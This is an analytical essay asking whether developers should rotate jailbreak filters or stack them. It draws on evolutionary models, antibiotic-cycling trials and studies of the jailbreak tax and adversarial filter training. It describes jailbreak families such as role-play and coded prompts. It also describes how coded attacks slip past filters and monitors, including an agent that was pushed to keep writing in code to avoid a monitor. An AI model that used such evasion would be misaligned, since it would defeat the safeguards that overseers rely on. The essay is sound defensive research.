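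[x(1 − x)]^(Nu/2 − 1)

On average, each family returns from the archive Nu/2 times every N steps. If this number is above 1, the population usually contains a fair mixture of both families. If it is below 1, one family dominates most of the time, but the dominant family keeps changing. With a population of 10,000, the dividing line is one archived jailbreak in every 5,000 new arrivals, so even rare returns can stop one family from taking over permanently.

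Because fixation is only temporary, a defender would want to know how often and for how long a harmful family dominates, as well as how long one family takes to reach fixation.

This makes an unblocked family harder to get rid of than resistant cells, which would need to die out only once, because the jailbreak would need to fail every time somebody tried it again. A single newcomer that spreads 10% better than everything else has about a 9% chance of taking over a large Moran population (1 − 1/1.1), and otherwise dies out by chance. If people bring it back ten separate times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 61%.

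New jailbreak families also keep arriving. Kim, Park and Yook (2016), in *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks*, modelled competing memes on a network and found that the balance between new and dying memes determined how popularity was distributed. When new memes arrived at a low but steady rate, a few became very popular and most stayed obscure. The families that Shen and colleagues found roughly fit that pattern, but many other processes would produce it too.

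Re-entry also removes one of the main reasons for stopping treatment early. A doctor who treats for too long may run out of sensitive cells, but a defender can't lose a jailbreak family in quite the same way. If a filter blocks role-play jailbreaks for a year, people will still have the old prompts when it is turned off, and the prompts may work again unless developers have also trained the model to refuse them. The only reason to leave a familiar family unblocked, then, is that it might be suppressing something worse at that moment.

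### What would competitive release look like?

Vaccine researchers have faced almost the same question with the pneumococcus, a bacterium that lives in children's noses and throats. It has more than 90 types, and the early vaccines covered fewer than ten. After vaccination began, the types they left out became more common. According to *S. pneumoniae transmission according to inclusion in conjugate vaccines*, mathematical models predict this kind of replacement when the types compete directly and immunity to one does not protect against another.

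But some apparent increases are not real. *Use of Multiplex Quantitative PCR*, a study of vaccinated and unvaccinated African children, found that some types had spread, while others were already present and had only become easier to detect once the vaccine removed the dominant type, an effect called unmasking. The same could happen with jailbreaks. If analysts classify each prompt by its most obvious technique, they will count one that combines role-play with coded text as role-play. If a filter then makes people drop the role-play, coded text will seem to become more common even if people use it no more than before.

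Counting shares instead of numbers causes another false alarm. Suppose attackers make 800 attempts a week with family A and 200 with family B, and the defender switches on a filter that blocks only A. Here are some possible results, with invented numbers:

| What happens | Attempts with A | Attempts with B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| A's users give up or leave | 100 | 200 | 67% |
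| Some of A's users switch to B | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| A had been drawing people to B | 100 | 120 | 55% |

B's share rises sharply in all three cases after the filter is turned on, but only the switch to B is competitive release. In the last case, A had been helping B, so blocking A reduced both.

Even a rise from 200 to 500 might have happened anyway, for example because someone posted a good version of B that week. A developer could best test this by switching on the filter against A for a random half of its users and comparing the number of B attempts in each half. If B grows more where A is blocked, that is competitive release. For rotation to work, B would also have to shrink again after the filter was switched off. People in the filtered half may post what they find on public forums, where people in the other half can copy it. This would make the effect look smaller than it is, so it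 might be better to randomise by country or language.

The developer would also need to check whether people had switched families or only reworded their prompts. A similar question arises with vaccines, because a bacterial lineage can survive one by changing its type. *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* used surveillance data from 2002 to 2023 and genome sequences to compare what happened with scenarios in which only the mix of lineages changed, or only the types within them. Changes within surviving lineages accounted for about 82% of the replacement. If jailbreaks behave like this, most of what looks like a new family after a patch may be the old one reworded.

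None of these jailbreak studies reports competitive release, though one came close to being able to test for it. OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the average success rate of prompts in the 11 large families from 67% to 10%. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, and three still worked more than 80% of the time. Competitive release should happen when, as here, the popular types are suppressed and a few rare, resistant ones remain. But the researchers stopped collecting prompts within two months of the update and do not report whether those three spread.

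## Does evading a filter cost a jailbreak anything?

Many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. This loss of quality is the closest parallel researchers have measured to the disadvantage that drug resistance can give cancer cells. But the loss shrinks as models become more capable, and some jailbreaks that make answers much worse still don't get past current filters.

Rotation works only if jailbreaks that evade a filter are at a disadvantage when that filter is off. The same is true of the closed treatment cycles, where the resistant type has to become relatively less common while the treatment is off. Suppose a filter blocks family A and misses family B, and that A makes up 80% of attempts and B 20%. Suppose too that in each week with the filter on, enough people switch from A to B to double the ratio of B to A. If B has no disadvantage when the filter is off, the ratio stays the same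 during a week's pause and doubles again in the next week of filtering. After four weeks on and four weeks off, B makes up 80% of attempts.

If B does have a disadvantage, a long enough pause can undo the doubling. Let c be the fraction by which the ratio of B to A falls in each week with the filter off. The number of weeks off that the defender needs for each week on is then

ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − c)

For a cost of 20%, this is about three weeks. For a cost of 5%, it is more than 13 weeks, and A gets through in every one of them.

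B must also be at a disadvantage relative to A. If both families make answers 30% worse, A gains no advantage over B during a pause. Showing that jailbreaks in general make answers worse is therefore not enough.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

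Normal accuracy is the model's accuracy when nothing makes it refuse. Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answers. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. One jailbreak gets it to answer 50 of them, 30 correctly, so its accuracy is 60% and the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%. Another gets it to answer all 100, but only 40 correctly, so the tax is 50%. The second jailbreak has twice the tax but gives the attacker ten more correct answers. A measure of a jailbreak's fitness would therefore have to combine the tax with the success rate.

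The tax on dangerous requests is hard to measure, because judging the answers takes expertise and researchers rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues got around this by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers. They gave Llama models, which anyone can download, either a standing instruction to refuse or extra training in refusing. Claude 3.5 Haiku already refused harmful requests, so they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking. They kept only the problems Claude could still solve when a similar rewording mentioned unicorns or magic potions instead.

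They then tried eight jailbreaks. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and reached 26% on Claude. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. One jailbroken model misapplied a series of pay rises in a word problem and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. The most direct ways of undoing refusal training left accuracy nearly intact, so the training did not cause these losses.

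So a jailbreak can overcome a model's refusals without making its answers much worse. But these experiments did not include a separate filter, and the models are now old.

### More capable models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested newer models, along with filters in use at the time. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five of Anthropic's Claude models and measured accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would also look for the best way to ask.

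The table shows their results for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the average loss across all five benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report the averages for Haiku 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The other averages are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average under jailbreaks | Average loss, five benchmarks |
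|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Even the 7.7% loss comes mostly from one benchmark, on DNA cloning, where Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was 3.5%.

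The trend arose because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in some kind of code, which weaker models often failed to decode. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. For the jailbreaks that did not use a code, the loss was generally in single digits from Sonnet 4 upwards.

Performance fell more on tasks that need more reasoning. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps most, and 12.0% on the benchmark where it helps least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

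Nikolić and colleagues had found neither pattern. Their largest Llama model lost about as much as the smaller ones, and losses were no larger on harder maths. The choice of jailbreaks may explain some of the disagreement. Some of the heaviest losses in their study came from jailbreaks that use another language model to rewrite the request, whereas Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates. A more capable model is better at decoding a request, but it can't recover a detail that the rewriting has removed. However, the rewriting models were instructed not to change the question itself, so this explanation is uncertain.

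The newer study is the better guide for a current Claude model, but it covers only one developer's models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones.

### Does the loss buy any evasion?

A jailbreak tax counts as a cost of resistance only if jailbreaks that evade a filter reduce the model's ability more than those it blocks. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic's filters protected. Some complex codes got 52% to 92% of the prompts past the filter but reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. These codes resemble drug-resistant cells in that they do better than the simple jailbreaks the filter blocks while it is on, but give worse answers than many of them while it is off.

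Most of the jailbreaks rarely got through, whether the loss they caused was large or small. The strongest automated attack evaded the deployed filters with almost no loss. Pausing a filter would do little to hold back a family of jailbreaks that evades filters with so little loss, yet this is the kind of family that rotation is supposed to restrain.

The size of the loss also matters for families that have one. Suppose people copy jailbreaks each week in proportion to how useful the answers are, and suppose A has no loss and B has the average loss. With Haiku 4.5's average, the earlier formula gives 1.7 weeks with the filter off for each week on. With Opus 4.6's at maximum effort, it gives nearly nine. These figures are only illustrative, because the averages include many jailbreaks that the filter blocks. But if the loss keeps shrinking, each new generation of models would need longer pauses.

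Attackers may not respond to a small loss in answer quality. A cell that grows 8% more slowly falls behind automatically, but an attacker can respond to worse answers only after noticing them or hearing about them from someone who has. If one jailbreak gives 80% correct answers and another 74%, an attacker would need to ask about 770 questions with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. An attacker who cannot check the answers would not detect it even with that many questions. On a forum, a jailbreak that works but gives slightly worse answers probably looks as good as any other.

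Zhu and colleagues have preliminary evidence that jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. They tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, where it used tools and delegated parts of the work. Across nine jailbreaks, with 30 tasks for each, the average loss was 40%, compared with between 8% and 15% on single questions.

However, some of this loss came from the steps needed to avoid a monitor. When the researchers simply gave the agent coded instructions, it decoded them once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor would have caught. They therefore pushed it to keep writing in code, and it complied only part of the time. An attacker has no reason to do this while the monitor is off, and can get better answers by dropping the code. Coded attacks would therefore become rarer during a pause, as rotation requires, but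 attackers who know how to make them could resume as soon as the monitor returns.

### Time, money and account bans

The tax measures only the quality of the answers. Attackers also spend time and money, and they risk losing their accounts.

A jailbreak attempt usually costs little. On four of the five benchmarks, the median jailbreak in Zhu and colleagues' collection added between 1,300 and 2,200 tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. On the DNA cloning benchmark, it added nearly 16,000. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, that is about one cent per attempt on the four benchmarks and eight cents on DNA cloning. Jailbreaks that added more tokens also tended to cause a larger loss of ability.

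Finding a jailbreak can cost far more. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the safeguards of AI models, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable one. In its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

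The cost of a ban is harder to estimate. If a replacement account costs $20 and one attempt in 100 leads to a ban, bans add an average of 20 cents per attempt, which is more than the tokens cost. But bans create a cost of resistance only if they fall more heavily on people who use B. A developer could leave a filter running silently during a pause and ban the people it detects, but because the filter recognises A and misses B, most of those bans would fall on people who use A. Other kinds of monitoring might still detect B, for instance because long coded prompts look strange to a human reviewer. There seem to be no published figures on how often different families lead to bans.

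### Paying once or paying every time

A cost of discovery and a cost at each use have very different effects on how a family spreads. If a jailbreak costs D to find and u each time someone uses it, the average cost over n uses is

D/n + u

If D is $300 and u is one cent, the first ten uses cost an average of $30.01 each. The average falls to 31 cents over 1,000 uses and 1.3 cents over 100,000, approaching u as the number of uses grows. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum doesn't pay D.

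Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that people can reuse. Once they have the recipe for B, the effort of finding it gives them no reason to prefer A when the filter is off. In the formula for the length of a pause, c is then zero, so no pause is long enough.

A jailbreak that is hard to find is like a rare resistance mutation in a tumour. If resistance arises only once in a billion divisions but does not slow growth, the first resistant cell may take a long time to appear, but its descendants divide as fast as any other cell. In the Lotka–Volterra and replicator equations, the cost of resistance is a handicap that every resistant cell has for as long as it lives. For jailbreaks, only a handicap at each use works like that. Making jailbreaks harder to find is still valuable because it delays new families and may deter casual attackers, but it does not help a treatment holiday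 shrink an existing family.

Patching can make attackers pay repeatedly to find new jailbreaks. If each jailbreak costs $300 to find and gets 500 uses in the two weeks it lasts, attackers pay 60 cents per use for as long as the patching continues. But patches don't always come quickly. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. More importantly, a developer who can block B by continuing to patch it doesn't need to leave A open to hold B back.

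### Could severity grades measure fitness?

To compare families, a defender would need a common measure of how attractive each is to attackers. The nearest candidates are schemes for grading how dangerous a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed one in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scheme is modelled on security experts' ratings of software flaws and grades jailbreaks by the capability gained, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

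A jailbreak should be fitter, meaning that it spreads further, if it gives attackers more help, works for more kinds of request and takes less effort to use. If a family of jailbreaks evades a filter but scores lower on these criteria than the families the filter blocks, it might have a real cost of resistance.

In July, Anthropic published a draft system for scoring cybersecurity jailbreaks, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It scores capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Discoverability covers how hard the jailbreak is to obtain, and ease of weaponization covers the effort needed once the attacker has it. The draft therefore keeps discovery mostly separate from later effort, although some of that effort, such as building a tool around the jailbreak, may, like discovery, be needed only once.

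The draft also measures capability gain against the tools that attackers already have. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. It now scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's fitness should fall similarly, since few people will bother with a jailbreak for something they can get elsewhere.

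But the total score is a poor measure of fitness. It adds discoverability to the other three scores, so a jailbreak can be rated more severe simply because someone has published it. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. That rule is sensible for a warning system but would bias an estimate of fitness. The levels are also coarse. Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so two families could differ by far more than the 7.7% average loss on Opus 4.6 and still get the same level.

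## Is rotating filters better than keeping them all on?

Rotating filters is probably worse than keeping them all on, unless a developer cannot afford to run them together. An attacker who has two jailbreak families can switch to whichever one the current filter misses. No published study seems to have compared the two approaches for language models, so this comparison relies on arithmetic, experiments with related defences and what happened when hospitals rotated antibiotics.

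### Two filters and two families

Suppose filter 1 blocks 95% of jailbreak attempts from family A and none from family B, and filter 2 does the reverse. Each filter also wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests. Attackers have saved prompts from both families, and the model complies with any jailbreak that gets past the filters.

The defender could run both filters all the time, alternate them weekly, or have the system secretly pick one at random for each request. The table shows an attacker's chance of getting an answer within a given number of attempts. The calculation is for an attacker who doesn't know at first which filter is on, changes jailbreak family after each failure, and has an independent chance of getting past a filter on each attempt.

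| Schedule | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters always on | 5% | 10% | 23% | Up to 1% |
| One filter at random for each request | 52.5% | 77% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Filters alternate weekly | 52.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

Under weekly rotation, half of the attackers start with the family that gets through. The filter stops most of the others at first, but they learn from that failure to try the other family, which works. Even if the schedule is secret, attackers therefore need only about one attempt to find out which family works that week, and if someone posts the answer on a forum, others can skip that attempt.

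Picking a filter at random for each request is better, because the attacker can't tell from a failure which filter will run next. But the attacker can try again, and each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding. If the system instead assigned each user one filter permanently, a single failure would again reveal which filter it was.

Rotation wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests than stacking. Suppose the service gets a million harmless requests a week, along with 1,000 attackers who each make up to two attempts. Weekly rotation lets all 1,000 attackers through, compared with about 98 under stacking, and wrongly refuses 5,000 requests instead of up to 10,000. Rotation is therefore worth using only if a successful attack does less than about 5.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That might be true if the attacks only produce rude jokes, but it is not clear why the developer would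 need filters against those.

A developer worried about wrong refusals could also keep both filters on and make them less strict. Suppose that halving each filter's wrong refusals cuts the share of attacks it blocks from 95% to 90%. Together, the two filters would refuse no more harmless requests than rotation does, and 19% of attackers would get through in two attempts, compared with all of them under rotation.

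### Tolerating weak jailbreaks

The analysis so far leaves out family C, a family of jailbreaks that no filter blocks. Anyone who has a jailbreak from this family gets through under all three schedules, so rotation can help only by reducing the number of people who find or use one.

The argument for rotation is that people who already have an easy jailbreak have less reason to look for a strong one. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) similarly say that automated attackers have "little incentive to explore new strategies" once they can reliably jailbreak a fixed model. They are criticizing research that never updates the defender, and they do not measure the effect. But if real attackers behave this way, a developer might want to exploit it.

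Ignoring wrong refusals, leaving the weak jailbreaks open is worthwhile only if

W × h < S × H

Here W is the number of extra successes with weak jailbreaks, h is the harm each one does, S is the number of successes with C that the defender avoids, and H is the harm each of those would have done.

This condition may be harder to meet than it looks. Suppose 1,000 attackers each want one answer. Under weekly rotation, they all get their answers with A or B. At worst, stacking leads them all to find C and get the same answers. If an answer does the same harm whichever jailbreak produced it, rotation only ties with stacking even in that case.

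So the weak jailbreaks have to do less harm per success. How much less depends on p, the fraction of attackers who would use C if both filters were always on. Assume, generously, that rotation would stop every one of them from using it. Then S is p per attacker. W is 1 − 0.0975(1 − p), because 9.75% of the attackers without C would have got past both filters anyway. The condition becomes

h/H < p ÷ [1 − 0.0975(1 − p)]

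If 10% of attackers would otherwise use C, an answer obtained with A or B must do less than about 11% as much harm as one obtained with C.

The jailbreak tax is unlikely to produce such a large difference. Suppose A and B made answers 33% worse, the average loss on Haiku 4.5, while C made them no worse, and harm fell in proportion to answer quality. Rotation would then lead to less harm only if more than 65% of attackers would otherwise use C. If A and B instead made answers 7.7% worse, the loss on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the threshold would be 92%.

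The difference in harm would be much larger if weak jailbreaks worked only for mild requests, such as getting the model to swear. A developer could arrange this by leaving swearing unfiltered and always blocking requests about weapons. That might satisfy some of the people who jailbreak models for fun, but it is a permanent choice of what to filter and doesn't require rotation.

### Wider use brings a patch sooner

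Slowing the spread of C also has a drawback, because the developer is likely to notice and patch a jailbreak later when fewer people use it.

Suppose monitoring spots each use of C with probability d, people use it n times a week, and the developer takes L weeks to release a patch after first spotting it. The average number of uses before the patch is about

1/d + nL

The first part does not depend on how fast C spreads. If monitoring spots one use in 200, the developer will notice C after about 200 uses, whether those uses take two weeks or two years.

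With 100 uses a week and a patch within a day, people use C about 214 times over roughly two weeks before it stops working. If rotation cuts its use to ten a week, they use it about 201 times over 20 weeks. Rotation therefore prevents about 13 uses of C, but only by letting people use A or B for months.

Slow patching changes the result. If the patch takes eight weeks, C gets 1,000 uses in the first case and 280 in the second. A developer who patches this slowly might gain something from rotation, but would probably gain more from patching faster.

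The formula assumes the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak at least some of the time. Peng and colleagues discuss when this is realistic in their work on rapid patching. It helps if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use similar techniques to malicious attackers, and if people try a jailbreak on something minor before something dangerous. A skilled attacker who uses C once a month and tells nobody could escape notice for years.

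Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid patching may not be enough when a single answer can directly cause great harm. This objection applies more strongly to rotation, which lets some of those answers through by design.

### When a developer cannot run every filter

Reducing cost is a better reason to rotate filters. *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, a 2026 comparison of defences by safety, usefulness and cost, finds that they differ widely on all three. It recommends simple rule-based filters for general assistants that have to respond quickly, and more conservative model-based checks where blocking attacks matters most. Defences that use several rounds of model calls can add long delays.

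If a developer can afford to run only one of two filters at a time, the alternative to rotating them is to run the same one permanently. Attackers would soon learn to use the family of jailbreaks it misses, and would then succeed 100% of the time. Rotation makes them adapt again after each switch. If they take two days to notice each weekly switch, their success rate is 5% for two days and 100% for five, or 73% on average, which is still poor protection but better than a permanent filter would give.

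Rotation may not be the best way to save money either. The developer could run a cheap filter on every request and send only the suspicious ones to the expensive filters. It could also run an expensive filter on a random sample of requests and ban the people it catches. If that filter checks 10% of requests and detects 95% of the jailbreaks among them, it has an 86% chance of catching someone who makes 20 attempts. Random checks help because attackers cannot tell which request will lead to a ban. This approach does not depend on competition between jailbreak families, but it is less effective if banned people can easily open new accounts.

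Adding defences can also occasionally do harm. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated attacker searched separately for prompts to beat each of several defences. On one model, it succeeded 15% of the time with no defence and 50% against a defence that runs several altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. Most of that gap arose because the attacker found stronger prompts when searching against the defence. But when the researchers gave both systems the same prompts, attacks still succeeded more often with the defence (53%) than without it (42%).

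The likely reason is that this defence chooses between answers. If the model complies with most of the altered copies, the defence returns one of the harmful answers, even if the model would have refused the original prompt. A filter that can only block requests cannot turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Adding one to a stack may achieve little if it misses the same jailbreaks as the others, but it will not let through a prompt that they would have stopped.

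### Defences that keep changing

Security engineers sometimes change a computer network's configuration unpredictably, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. This technique, called moving-target defence, is the closest thing to rotation that researchers have tried on language models.

An early version of rotation switched between several chatbots instead of using one. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) reports that this system cut the attack success rate from 37.5% to zero and the share of requests refused from 50% to zero. However, the system also screened out unsafe and unhelpful answers, so the result does not show how much the switching contributed.

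A later experiment separates the two better. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) varied both the settings that control how a model picks its next word and the standing instructions it receives before each request. It tested five small open models against four kinds of attack. One version of the defence kept the settings fixed, and another picked them at random for each request. The full version also picked them at random, but favoured settings that had performed better against harmful prompts, and used standing instructions that had passed similar tests.

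Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and attack, the success rate was 16.0% with fixed settings, 14.9% with random ones and 4.0% with the full version. Unpredictability on its own made almost no difference. The improvement seems to have come from choosing better settings or better instructions, and a developer could keep those permanently. (It is hard to say which of the two mattered more. The algorithm printed in the paper gives *less* weight to settings that made the model refuse harmful prompts, which looks backwards, so the instructions may deserve most of the credit.)

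The full version did hold up well against attackers who searched for the settings most likely to make a model comply. On one model with no defence, this search raised one attack's success rate from 6% to 38%, while the rate against the full version stayed at 10%. But a developer could also prevent the search by fixing the settings.

Neither system switches whole filters on and off. The attacks in *FlexLLM* also used prompts other researchers had already prepared, so the experiment did not test attackers who had time to study a changing defence.

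### Rotating antibiotics

Hospitals have tested antibiotic rotation on real, evolving populations of bacteria. Intensive care units suit these tests because patients there receive a lot of antibiotics and staff can easily carry resistant bacteria between beds.

Doctors have compared two schedules for rotating antibiotics. In cycling, a whole hospital unit uses one antibiotic as its first choice for several weeks and then changes to another, which is like alternating filters weekly. In mixing, doctors change the antibiotic with each new course of treatment, so neighbouring patients are often on different drugs. This is like choosing a filter separately for each request. Stacking filters would be like giving every patient all the drugs at once.

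Using mathematical models, Bonhoeffer and colleagues concluded in 1997 that cycling was always worse than treating different patients with different drugs at the same time, and that giving everyone a combination was best in most cases. Bergstrom and colleagues, also using models, concluded in 2004 that cycling was unlikely to reduce resistance. Under cycling, bacteria that resist the current drug can spread from patient to patient for weeks before the unit changes it, whereas if patients are on different drugs, the next patient may already be taking one that kills those bacteria.

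Early trials were inconclusive because they used different schedules and often had weak designs. Van Duijn and Bonten (2014), in *Antibiotic rotation strategies to reduce antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacteria*, therefore planned a randomised trial in European intensive care units, in which each unit would try both cycling and mixing. The trial used six-week cycles, and van Duijn and colleagues published its main results in 2018. *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, a later analysis of individual patients, reports no change in how common resistant bacteria were across a unit, either in this trial or in other clinical studies of rotation.

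Another hospital study, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, compared mixing with six-week cycles. It found no significant difference in how often patients acquired resistant bacteria, how many died or how long they stayed in intensive care. It cites several earlier studies in which cycles of three months or longer promoted resistance to the drug in use, and sometimes to several drugs.

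These trials compared one kind of rotation with another, so they are not direct evidence about stacking. They do suggest that rotation does not reliably control resistance, even where resistant types compete for patients. The case for rotating filters is weaker than the case for rotating drugs for two other reasons. Side effects often prevent patients from taking every suitable drug at once, whereas many developers can run several filters together. An attacker who fails can also try another jailbreak within seconds, without waiting for it to spread.

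### Adding protection without removing any

Developers can train one filter on all jailbreak families, so they may not need to run a separate filter for each. The combined filter gives most of the protection of stacking separate filters and takes roughly as much compute as running one of them.

Peng and colleagues provided early evidence for this in 2024, when they trained a filter to block six attack strategies from one example of each. They compared five ways of updating a defence, and retraining the filter worked best. When they retrained it without machine-written imitations of the examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, including altered versions of the originals. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3% did. The researchers adjusted the retrained filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before, so the extra protection did not come from refusing more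 requests overall.

That method starts only after somebody finds a new jailbreak. Later researchers built automated attackers to find them first. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker targeted a model that earlier researchers had trained to resist jailbreaks, and it used its failed attempts to improve the next ones. Wang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse the attacks that had worked, and repeated the process once. The attacker's success rate fell from 73% at the start to 7% against the final model.

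The change in the mix of successful attacks looks rather like competitive release. Role-play and fiction made up about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round, more than any other category, but under 5% in the second. Neutral technical language and indirect questions took their place, at 24% and 22%. These are shares of the strategies that worked, so they don't show how often attacks succeeded. The low final success rate suggests that patching role-play did not leave the attacker better off.

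In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer contest and trained a separate filter instead of the model. Over 20 rounds, they retrained the filter on disguised prompts from an attacker with a growing collection of strategies. The final filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine test sets, compared with 89.0% for the best existing filter they tested. Training on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker gave only 89.6%, so continually generating attacks against the latest filter helped.

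Their results also show how an accumulating defence could come to refuse too many harmless requests. Nine-tenths of the training prompts in each round were harmless, and half of those were disguised, so that the filter would not learn to block every disguised request. The finished filter accepted nearly all ordinary questions and 80% of a harder set of harmless requests, designed to test for excessive refusals. Acceptance on the harder set fell to 59% when the researchers left out the disguised harmless prompts, and to 25% when they left out all the harmless prompts. A developer who keeps adding attacks to a filter without adding similar-looking harmless requests could therefore get far more wrong refusals than the worked example allows for.

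At least one commercial filter already improves in this way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that has produced most updates to a filter sold by the security company Sangfor since April 2026. Over two months, the system added protection against 14 of 15 new kinds of threat. The updated filter overtook fixed filters up to five times its size on six emerging threats, and remained about as good at general screening. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is evidence that frequent, cumulative updates are practical. According to the paper, most such filters stay unchanged after release.

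A developer can also store known attacks outside the filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) builds a knowledge base of attacks and refines it with feedback. In tests on more than ten attack families and three models, it detected 93.9% of attacks overall.

### Can new training undo old protection?

Training a filter or model on new attacks might weaken its protection against old jailbreaks, which would then start working again. AI researchers call this forgetting, and it would amount to rotating defences by accident.

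After each round, Wang and colleagues retrained the original model instead of continuing from the latest version. They did this to reduce forgetting, although they did not need many rounds.

In *DARWIN*, each round did continue from the previous filter. Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the filter at seven stages and tested every attacker against every filter. Later filters resisted the earlier attackers better than the earlier filters had, so there was no sign of general forgetting. The success rate of attack families that the researchers had kept out of training also fell, from 54% against the earliest saved filter to 26% against the last. When the attacker's collection of strategies stayed fixed at its starting size, the final rate was 49%.

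One reason for this good result may be that the attacker kept its old strategies as it found new ones, so the filter could keep training against them. A developer who trained only on the latest jailbreaks might do worse. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* warns that a defender trained only against the best current attack can remain vulnerable to others, though it reports no experiments with language models.

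Even cumulative training leaves many gaps. Qi and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 92% of cases against the model that Wang and colleagues had released, with up to 60 attempts per case. That model had learned to resist one attacker but was still easily broken by a stronger one, which is a reason to keep adding protection but not to remove any.

Developers can check for forgetting with fairly little effort. They already have the old jailbreaks, so they can rerun them after every update and add any that work again to the next round of training.

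## Can red-team samples tell a defender when to switch?

Red-team samples can show that a filter has stopped blocking a jailbreak family, but not how common that family is among attackers. A defender who rotates filters needs to know both. A dozen attempts may be enough to check a filter. Estimating the mix of families accurately enough to decide when to switch filters takes at least 150 jailbreaks picked at random from real traffic, and no number of red-team attempts can replace them.

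### Population noise and sampling error

Besides population noise, which changes the mix itself, the defender has to deal with sampling error, the gap between the true mix and an estimate from a limited sample. Sampling error exists even if the mix never changes.

Suppose attackers make a million jailbreak attempts a week on some service, and 10% of them use family B. If the mix behaved like a Moran process, chance would typically move B's share by about 0.04 percentage points in a week. Now suppose the defender examines 50 of those attempts, picked at random. On average five will come from B, but two or eight would not be surprising. For a share p and a sample of n, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

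√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a 10% share and 50 jailbreaks, the sampling error is 4.2 percentage points, about 100 times as large as the population noise. Examining more attempts reduces the sampling error but not the population noise, while having more attackers does the reverse.

This calculation works only if the 50 attempts are a random sample of what attackers do. Red-team attempts aren't, because red-teamers pick techniques that they expect to work or find interesting, or because they have been asked to cover a wide range. If 30% of their attempts use B but only 10% of attackers' attempts do, the estimate will still be close to 30% even after 10,000 red-team attempts.

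### Timing the search for a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this took ten minutes for one leading system and seven hours for another, roughly 40 times as long. An expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other categories.

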